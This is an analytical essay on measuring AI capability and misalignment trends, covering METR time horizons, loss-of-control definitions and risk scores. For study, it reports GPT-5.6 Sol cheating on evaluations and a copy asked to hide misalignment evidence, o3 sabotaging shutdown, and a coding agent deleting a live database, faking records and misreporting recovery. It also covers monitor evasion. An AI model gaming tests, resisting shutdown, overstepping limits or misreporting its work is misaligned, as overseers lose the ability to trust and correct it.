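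### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's test of messiness was limited because none of its tasks was very messy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) instead used figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI does their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

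Part of the gap comes from the projection. Naam estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than using horizons METR had measured. Naam acknowledges that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The gap is smaller without the index. METR measured an 80% horizon of 54 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is four or five times the internal figure, though a newer model would probably show a larger difference.

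The comparison also depends on whose time the companies counted. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software on the same tasks. If OpenAI's figure is based on how long its own engineers would take, adjusting for this alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work but grow at similar rates, so a low horizon on office tasks would only mean that AI reaches a given horizon on them later. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle whether growth rates differ. If the difference persists, METR's doubling time describes progress on tasks that a program can score, but is a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

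Other evidence shows that high scores do not guarantee usable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR has responded by testing judgment directly. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated it on five difficult tasks, one of which was based on a set of rated conceptual arguments. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did poorly on them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. These tests address the criticism, but they lack what made the graph useful. Five tasks are too few for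 a curve, and METR cannot cheaply run and mark thousands of attempts when people have to grade the answers.

### A few tasks that companies already train for

In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong user shash42 counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that determined the best models' horizons at the time. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, so a company could buy similar tasks, train on them and raise its model's horizon considerably by solving one or two more. shash42 argues that companies want these skills anyway, as OpenAI has said of its Codex coding models, so METR measures the work where progress is fastest. The post does not accuse any company of gaming the measurement on purpose.

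METR keeps about 85% of the suite private, which makes it hard to train on the tasks themselves but doesn't prevent training on similar ones. Most models have similar 50% horizons with and without the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon was 40% shorter without them, and nearly all of the difference came from the RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. METR concluded that the model is good at this kind of problem and that a few tasks can change a horizon substantially.

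Defenders of the graph also point out that other benchmarks show similar trends. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's article for Transformer, disputes that these are independent confirmation, because many of them rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. Agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence if the same bias affects them all.

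### GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating broke the measurement in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR started with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

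METR's usual rule is to mark such runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | The model could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Left out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h | The model would have done about as well as on comparable tasks where it did not cheat |
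| Count as successes | over 270 h | none given | The model could have solved them honestly, or cheating is a fair way to succeed |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at the latest rate. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure puts the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the last is nearly seven working weeks.

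METR did not consider any of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge the model's capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Because this conclusion relied partly on the trend, it can't serve as an independent test of the trend.

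Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is supposed to describe what the model can do when it tries to solve the task. The model did not try on the four attempts where it cheated, so nobody knows whether it could have solved them. More runs would reduce the statistical error around each percentage but would not help decide which one to use.

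Misaligned behaviour therefore left the capability number undefined. The first section's formula treats capability and propensity as separate factors, but METR could not measure capability without knowing what the model would have done with a different propensity. The usual rule also distorts rankings, because a model caught cheating scores lower than an equally able honest one, and a model that cheats undetected scores higher.

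METR could try to prevent the cheating with stricter instructions, since it believes the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts affects how often models cheat. Stricter instructions might have produced a usable number, but METR would have to retest the older models under them to keep the trend comparable, and a model might cheat anyway.

METR interpreted the misbehaviour fairly optimistically. OpenAI had also shared incidents from inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. Because the model misbehaved openly, METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would reward a model for hiding its intentions. OpenAI's legal and communications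 teams had to approve the report, though METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

### What a measure of misalignment would inherit

A misbehaviour rate would be hard to estimate precisely when models rarely misbehave, just as time horizons are when models rarely fail. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Six runs on each of 228 tasks make 1,368 trials, so observing no misbehaviour in any of them would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%.

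However, repeated runs are not independent. Fithian and Nguyen found that a model's runs on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. If misbehaviour is as repetitive, a tester learns little more from six runs of a task than from one, and the upper limit on its rate is closer to 3/228, or 1.3%. At that rate, a million real tasks could include up to about 13,000 cases.

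A measure of misalignment would also depend on a small set of tasks, and the problem would probably be worse. METR can choose tasks to cover a range of human times, but there is no agreed list of the situations in which a model might misbehave. A few tempting situations could dominate the rate of misbehaviour, as a few research problems dominated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Companies could also train models to behave well in situations that resemble the published tests. Finally, someone has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, and that decision changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 24.

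Most errors in the time horizon affect old and new models in much the same way, so they have little effect on the doubling time. Errors in a misalignment trend may be less consistent. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they might have learned to evade detection. In that case, testers would miss a larger share of misbehaviour with each new model, which would distort the trend.

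## Definitions of loss of control that can be counted

METR could draw a trend because task length has an agreed unit and a program can check whether an agent has finished. Loss of control has no agreed unit, or even an agreed meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found no common one. Some apply only to AI that is more intelligent than people, some concern oversight rather than control, and some require that nobody has a clear way to regain control. Researchers using different definitions would therefore count different things.

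| Loss of control means that... | What one could count | Unit | Does it change by degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way back | Such events | Events | No |
| AI causes harm that is large and hard to stop | Damage | Dollars | Yes |
| People cannot stop or undo an AI's actions in time | Time needed to intervene | Minutes | Yes |
| People can no longer set goals and reliably achieve them | Goals achieved, out of goals set | Per cent | Yes |
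| People slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state | Decisions that people still make | Per cent | Yes |
| Warning signs build up | Kinds and spread of misbehaviour | Levels 0 to 5 | In steps |
| Motive, capability and evasion occur together | Test scores for each | 0 to 1 | Yes |

### An event that has not happened

The first definition in the table comes from the International AI Safety Report. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, traces this kind of definition to early AI safety work, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not.

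The count so far is zero, and a run of zeros doesn't show whether the risk is rising or falling. If the chance of such an event were 1% in the first year and doubled every year, reaching 16% in the fifth, there would still be a 72% chance of no event in all five years. The first event counted might also be the catastrophe that the count was meant to warn about.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) do not estimate likelihoods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. One reason they give is that loss of control has no past catastrophes and no accepted list of steps, and tests of propensity are still immature. By contrast, analysts of cyberattacks can split an attack into standard steps and estimate a probability for each from past cases.

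Anyone who wants a trend therefore has to count smaller events or measure the conditions that come before a large one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes smaller events that already happen. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

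A count of such cases would be above zero, but it would mostly reflect how many people use AI agents. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include these cases, since the code treats loss of control as a risk to the whole European market.

### Damage in dollars

Stix and colleagues propose a graded scheme instead. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rate each scenario on *severity*, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and on *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both ratings come from the estimated damage:

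score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

One dollar of damage scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The scheme has three categories:

- *Deviation* is harm below about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. The figure comes from a US government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation.
- *Bounded loss of control* is harm above that line which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
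- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

This scale shares some of the strengths of measuring time horizons in hours, as METR does. Doubling the damage adds about two points anywhere on the scale, so a deleted database and a collapsed power grid can be plotted on the same axis.

However, Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate to rate both severity and persistence, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph. They accept that the two are not always equivalent. Persistence could have its own unit, such as the hours between an AI's first harmful action and when people stop the AI.

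The trend in yearly damage would also be erratic. If a thousand incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 billion, that one makes up 99% of the total. The total also depends heavily on what people have entrusted to AI, because a mistake that does no damage in a test environment can do a great deal when the same model makes it in a hospital. Damage can also come long after the loss of control that caused it. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when it began.

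They built the scheme to sort scenarios and recommend using the term "loss of control" only for the two upper categories. The smallest of their 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, and they know of no real incident on that scale, so the count under their recommendation is again zero.

### Stopping an AI in time

Safety engineers in other industries have used a more practical idea of control for decades. In their model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller keeps a process within safe limits by watching it and intervening. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this model to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In their account, people have lost control when the system operates outside its safe limits, even if no part has broken.

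STPA, the hazard analysis method that goes with the model, identifies four kinds of unsafe control action. The controller may fail to act when necessary, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or act for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration errors to be especially hard to avoid, because an AI can work much faster than the people controlling it.

Carlucci and colleagues applied the same method and two related ones to an imaginary AI company whose agents write much of its code. They define loss of control there as the point at which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. In one of their examples, a command to shut down an agent arrives after the agent has done the damage.

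"In time" could be measured by comparing how long staff have to stop a harmful change with how long they need. Suppose the change takes two hours to spread beyond repair, and staff need 30 minutes to notice and stop it. They have four times as long as they need. If the next model works four times as fast, the change will spread beyond repair in 30 minutes, and staff who work at the same speed as before will have no time to spare.

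The ratio of time available to time needed changes gradually, and it becomes dangerous below 1, when staff have less time than they need. A company can record how long its staff need, but the time before damage becomes irreversible is harder to know, and someone would have to estimate it separately for each kind of change.

Carlucci and colleagues do not propose this ratio, but they recommend that companies report the delay between an alert and an intervention. Their other measures include the share of agent activity under monitoring, the volume of agent-written code compared with what reviewers can handle, and the number and age of exceptions to security rules. These figures could reveal a gradual weakening of control caused by many individually reasonable decisions, such as granting one more exception, switching off an alarm that has never caught anything, or leaving the review rules alone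 while the volume of code grows. Monitoring can also become less effective overnight if a company adopts a new model while its monitors are still set up for the old one.

In a count of gaps in what AI companies publish, four kinds of control, including the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, had no named person or team in charge. Companies may have filled these roles without saying so.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not check whether any company's controls are declining. The figures would also provide little information about a model that avoids detection. A company could respond to every alert within a minute while its agents did serious harm that triggered no alert.

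### Control as getting what one wants

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that researchers discuss losing control at length without first explaining what control is. They draw partly on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines, organisms and organisations. Control, in their definition, is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

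- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call *requisite variety*.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

On this account, disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI gains it. Control also depends on whose control is being assessed and at what level. A delivery manager who lets an AI plan the routes gives up control of them, but may have better control over whether parcels arrive on time.

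The obvious way to count loss of control is to measure the share of their goals that people achieve. This share can change gradually, and it applies to a person, a company or a country. But people can raise it by setting easier goals, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession. A researcher would need to fix the list of goals and the group of people in advance, as METR fixes its tasks, and then separate the effect of AI from other causes.

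*Gradual disempowerment*, a term from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), is this kind of loss on the scale of a whole society. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the argument, incentives could cause the economy, culture and states each to drift away from what people want, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. *Signals in the Noise* describes people losing control through drift, dependency and displacement from the systems that govern their lives.

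Kulveit and colleagues include estimating disempowerment among their remedies. One could track the share of loan decisions, court filings or code changes that a person makes or checks. But this share also falls when delegation succeeds. A firm that gives its bookkeeping to an AI and could take it back within a week is less dependent on the AI than one that dismissed its accountants years ago and no longer understands its own accounts. One would therefore also need to measure how long it would take people to take the work back and how much it would cost them. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their scheme because it was too uncertain.

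### Warning levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War for early warning of threats such as missile launches. An *indicator* is something to watch for, and an *indication* is evidence that it is happening. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, gradual drift in behaviour, and *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The indications that researchers and users report determine a warning level.

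| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Several research findings on one indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

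The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on the framework says the levels should help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene. A small number of levels suits that purpose, provided that people can agree on which one currently applies. The report takes no position on this, and one of its examples shows why agreement might be difficult.

The example is a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, apparently the same incident that Stix and colleagues mention. The assistant then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at level 2. But it also has features of level 4, because the assistant did measurable harm and concealed it, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in it. The levels join their conditions with "and/or",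 so it is unclear whether a case must meet one or all of them.

The levels also ignore how often a model misbehaves. In early trials by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, which is a level 1 indication, but sabotage in a single run would have been one too. The level can also rise because more people are looking for misbehaviour, and it has no obvious way to fall, since old findings still count. Counting only evidence from the past year would allow it to fall.

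### A score for motive, capability and evasion

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt at a single number for loss of control. Some theories of crime hold that people do harm when motive, ability and weak control come together. The paper applies this idea to AI, as METR and Anthropic do less formally in their risk reports. It splits the three factors into 13 aspects and measures these with 29 tests.

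| Factor | Aspects | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy | Around 0.5 or more in many models for pro-AI bias and sycophancy, lower for curiosity |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 0.58 to 0.74 for knowledge of these threats |
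| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Average of 0.71 for situational awareness, 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for hiding abilities |

Every test gives a score from 0 to 1. The score for an aspect is the average of its tests, and the score for a factor is the average of its aspects. The loss-of-control score multiplies the three factors:

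LoC = M × C × E

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would have an overall score of about 0.10, the product of the three. Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, plus versions of three of them with reasoning switched off, and the overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These scores look low partly because multiplying fractions gives a smaller number. For example, three factors of 0.39 give 0.06, and three of 0.55 give 0.17. They consider these scores too low for a real loss of control, but nobody knows what score would be high enough.

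Some tests measure behaviour that is not clearly misaligned. Half of the curiosity score is how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which is usually what a user wants. The evasion tests cover whether a model notices monitoring and whether it can mislead a monitor or interfere with it. Noticing is much more common than interfering, as the averages in the table show.

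Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by building 20 scenarios in isolated environments and writing 20 versions of each, for 400 cases. Each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one kind of evasion. A model fails a case if it carries out the harmful action and a monitor misses it. The monitor was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is older and weaker than most of the models in the study. In a separate role, GPT-4.1 also judged whether the harmful action had taken place.

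Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation was strong, at 0.84, but it comes from only 13 models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if all 13 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.57 when Huang and colleagues compared scores and failure rates for each model in each scenario. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting which scenarios will lead to failures.

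It is also unclear how far these failures reflect the models' own aims. In one published example, the agent's standing instructions were to hide a copy of some malware before deleting the original. A model that did so was following a malicious instruction, which is closer to misuse than to misalignment. The scenarios show more about how readily a model goes along with harmful prompts and gets past a weak monitor than about what it would do unprompted.

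### Why the strongest models are out of order

Larger models and models that reason before answering tend to have higher scores. Reasoning alone raised the motive scores of three Qwen models by 18% to 33%. But among the strongest models, scores no longer rise consistently with capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, yet Gemini failed the scenarios more often. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in evasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised monitoring well but was much less likely to act against it.

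The scores have not levelled off at a safe maximum. Strong models differ less in what they know about dangerous subjects, so their scores differ largely because of motive and evasion. Huang and colleagues suspect that each developer's alignment work strongly affects both.

A single trend line plotted against capability would therefore miss much of the difference between the leading models. A separate line for each developer would be better, but this study includes only one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is too few to draw those lines. All three companies have since released stronger models.

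The score also partly reflects capability, which is one of its three factors and can raise results on several of the evasion tests. A more capable model could therefore appear more dangerous even if its motives had not changed. *Safetywashing* warned of the opposite problem, that companies could present capability gains as safety gains.

### Multiplying or adding

Huang and colleagues multiply the factors because they think loss of control requires all three. A capable model with no misaligned motive should score zero, whereas averaging the factors could give it a high score. The choice can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented models:

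| | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.43 |

Model B is slightly more dangerous by the product, and Model A is clearly more dangerous by the average.

The choice can also create or remove a trend. Suppose that from one generation to the next, a developer's models go from 0.6 to 0.9 on capability and from 0.3 to 0.2 on motive, while evasion stays at 0.4. The product is 0.072 both times, but the average rises from 0.43 to 0.50. If all three factors instead grew by 10% per generation, the product would double in about two and a half generations and the average in a little over seven. (Neither could do so for long, since no score can exceed 1.)

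Multiplying the three factors is the better choice if all three are necessary, but the framework is inconsistent because it averages the five motives, even though one strong motive is enough to make a model dangerous. A model that scores 1 for power-seeking and 0 for the other four gets a motive score of 0.2, the same as a model that scores 0.2 for all five. For the individual scenarios, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the three aspects that each scenario involves.

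The formula in the first section multiplies a number of opportunities by two rates, so it gives a number of events. The loss-of-control score is also a product, but it has no such unit. It also leaves out the number of opportunities, so it would be the same for a model that answers homework questions and one that runs a power station.

The correlation of 0.84 does not show whether multiplying the factors is right, because Huang and colleagues do not compare multiplying with averaging. The two methods might predict failures about equally well in this study, since they usually rank models alike when the factors vary over a narrow range. They would differ most for a model that is very capable and almost free of misaligned motives, which is what developers are trying to build.

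An experiment could test the rule more directly. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples of good behaviour that targeted the three motives on which it had scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. If the factors multiply, and failure rates are proportional to the score, its motive score should have fallen by about the same proportion, a little over a fifth. Repeating this with different models and amounts of training would show whether a model's failure rate falls in proportion to its motive score.

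## Choosing a scale on which misalignment shows a trend

The product and the average of Huang and colleagues' three factors can show opposite trends for the same models. Much simpler measures have the same problem, because a behaviour that changes steadily from one model generation to the next can look flat, abrupt or exponential depending on how researchers score it, what they divide by and which axis scale they use.

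### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that larger models have but small ones lack, and that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. This was a safety concern because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

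A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a whole answer of *L* tokens right is

accuracy = p^L

If only perfect answers earn credit, even a small error rate per step greatly lowers the score on a task with many steps. On a 50-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% increases the success rate from 0.5% to 61% and cuts the average number of mistakes from 5 to 0.5.

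The table follows five invented model generations, each of which makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed without a mistake half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 2 | 95% | 2.5 | 8% | 14 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 1.3 | 28% | 27 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.6 | 53% | 55 |
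| 5 | 99.4% | 0.3 | 73% | 111 |

Accuracy per step looks almost flat after the second generation. Success on the 50-step task starts near zero and then rises sharply. The length of task completed half the time doubles with each generation, as METR's time horizon does every few months. The last column calculates this length as ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), where *s* is the required success rate and *p* is the accuracy per step. The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which points out that a time horizon can therefore grow exponentially even while each improvement in accuracy per step is smaller than the last.

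Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance, so some of their earlier scores of zero had come from using too few questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

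Success rates on a harmful plan with many steps would follow the same pattern as on the 50-step task. Testers who counted only completed acts of sabotage would record almost none for the first generation, then successes in more than a quarter of attempts two generations later. Testers who recorded how far each attempt got would have earlier warning of this increase. Partial credit helps only with the part of the problem that depends on ability, because a model that never attempts sabotage earns none, however capable it is.

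### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Later work found that a smoother score does not always remove the jump, and that some smooth scores are poor measures. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724. By edit distance the answer is only one token from correct, but it is wrong by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance hardly separated easy questions from hard ones and was barely related to whether the answer was right.

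Berti and colleagues also object to a graph in which Schaeffer and colleagues plot accuracy on a logarithmic axis. A rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest there because it takes up no more space than a rise from 1% to 10%. Anyone using the table above would still care a great deal whether accuracy was 10% or nearly 100%.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) changed the horizontal axis instead, plotting exam performance against *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It found a tipping point that remained under two continuous scores, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

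Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports each side. They trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At some sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add long numbers and one that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained one model at each size could have seen either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

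The same thing happened when they reset the last part of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to random values and then trained the whole model further. They did this 80 times on each of several mixtures of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs never learned to answer in the right format. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all 80 learned the format. The two groups were still visible under a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking had not created them.

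Zhao and colleagues studied skills, and nobody knows whether misaligned tendencies split in this way. If they do, trends in misbehaviour would be hard to interpret, because the public usually sees only one finished model per generation. A rise in deception between two releases could come from the second model's larger size or from chance variation between training runs. Rescoring the transcripts with partial credit would show whether the scoring caused the jump, but ruling out chance would require more training runs.

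### Scores with a ceiling and scores without one

A misbehaviour rate always lies between 0% and 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* how much this difference can matter. They ask whether models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually catch up with models whose budgets grow exponentially. Both kinds improve as chips and algorithms get better, but at different speeds.

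They prove that the gap eventually shrinks to nothing on any score with a ceiling, because both kinds of model end up close to the ceiling. On a score without a ceiling, the gap can last or widen forever. For well-behaved scores of this kind, it closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. They illustrate this with two graphs of the same underlying trend in METR's data. The cheaper models fall further and further behind when measured by time horizon, but when measured by the chance of completing a one-hour task, they fall behind at first and then catch up.

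One can often convert a score that has a ceiling into one that doesn't. Engineers, for example, describe reliability in *nines*. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. For an error rate ε, the number of nines is log₁₀(1/ε), which has no upper limit. If a model's rate of good behaviour rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, its score on a scale from 0 to 100 barely changes, but it gains one nine at each step.

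Nines also make it easier to see how much compute progress takes. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate on a benchmark takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, under the usual relation between compute and prediction error. Misbehaviour may not follow the same relation, since companies also train against it directly.

Counting nines has a drawback for rare behaviour. A test that finds no violations gives a rate of zero, which would mean infinitely many nines. Researchers could instead plot the upper confidence limit on the rate, which is about 3/*n* when *n* trials find no violations, but a company could then appear to gain a nine by running ten times as many tests on an unchanged model.

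### Weighting misbehaviour by the harm it does

Fogelson and colleagues use misalignment as one of their examples. A benchmark can give the share of tasks on which a model misbehaves, but more capable models can do more damage each time. They suggest measuring expected harm instead:

H = ε × r^t

Here ε is the misbehaviour rate, *t* is time, and *r* is the factor by which the harm from one instance grows per unit of time. If the misbehaviour rate falls from 4% to 1% over two model generations while the harm per instance triples each generation, each instance ends up doing nine times as much harm. Expected harm per task then rises by a factor of 2.25 (from 4% × 1 to 1% × 9), even though the model misbehaves a quarter as often.

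The result depends heavily on *r*. Expected harm would be unchanged if harm per instance doubled each generation, but would have fallen by 44% if harm per instance grew by half each generation. To keep expected harm from rising, the misbehaviour rate has to fall by at least a factor of *r* every generation. Fogelson and colleagues do not estimate *r*, so a severity-weighted graph could slope up or down depending on the value guessed.

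Stix and colleagues' dollar estimates are one way to measure *r*, but they cover only imagined scenarios, and a few extreme cases would dominate an estimate from real incidents. Publishing the rate and the severity separately would let readers apply their own weights.

Anyone drawing such a graph also has to decide which models to include. Fogelson and colleagues note that the least aligned model available matters most if one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, but the average matters more if many well-behaved systems can defend against a few bad ones. The average could improve every year while the worst available model became more dangerous.

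### Per run, per hour or per opportunity

The researcher Jardine argues that counts of cyberattacks are misleading unless they are divided by the size of the internet, according to a 2015 column on security statistics published by USENIX, a computing association. For AI agents, the right divisor is less obvious, and dividing by the number of runs, the most convenient choice, introduces a trend of its own.

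To illustrate, take an agent with a constant 0.1% chance of a violation in each hour of work. The chance of at least one violation in a run of *n* hours is

P = 1 − 0.999^n

If a model has a constant 0.1% chance of a violation in each hour of work, the chance of at least one violation is 0.2% in a 2-hour run and 3.9% in a 40-hour run. If users give later models 40-hour tasks instead of 2-hour ones, the rate per run rises nearly twentyfold with no change in how the models behave. Time horizons have been growing quickly, so a graph of violations per run could make progress in capability look like a decline in alignment.

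Dividing by hours removes this effect. It also allows a measure that resembles METR's. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord treated the 50% time horizon as the half-life of an agent's success. A *violation half-life* would be the amount of work after which half of all runs contain at least one violation:

violation half-life = ln 2 / λ

When λ is small, it is about equal to the chance of a violation per hour. At 0.1% per hour, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.001, or 693 hours, a little over 17 working weeks. If λ halved with each generation, the half-life would double, and one could plot it on the same axis as the time horizon. An agent with a time horizon of 40 hours and a violation half-life of 693 hours would usually fail at a long task well before it broke a rule.

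This is only an illustration, and the assumption of a constant rate may well be wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since withdrawn the constant-rate explanation for task failures, because agents' risk of failing seems to fall as a task goes on. The paper adds that success curves across different tasks cannot show whether the risk falls during each task or whether some tasks are riskier than others, so that the longest runs are mostly on the safer tasks. Repeating the same tasks many times can distinguish these two explanations.

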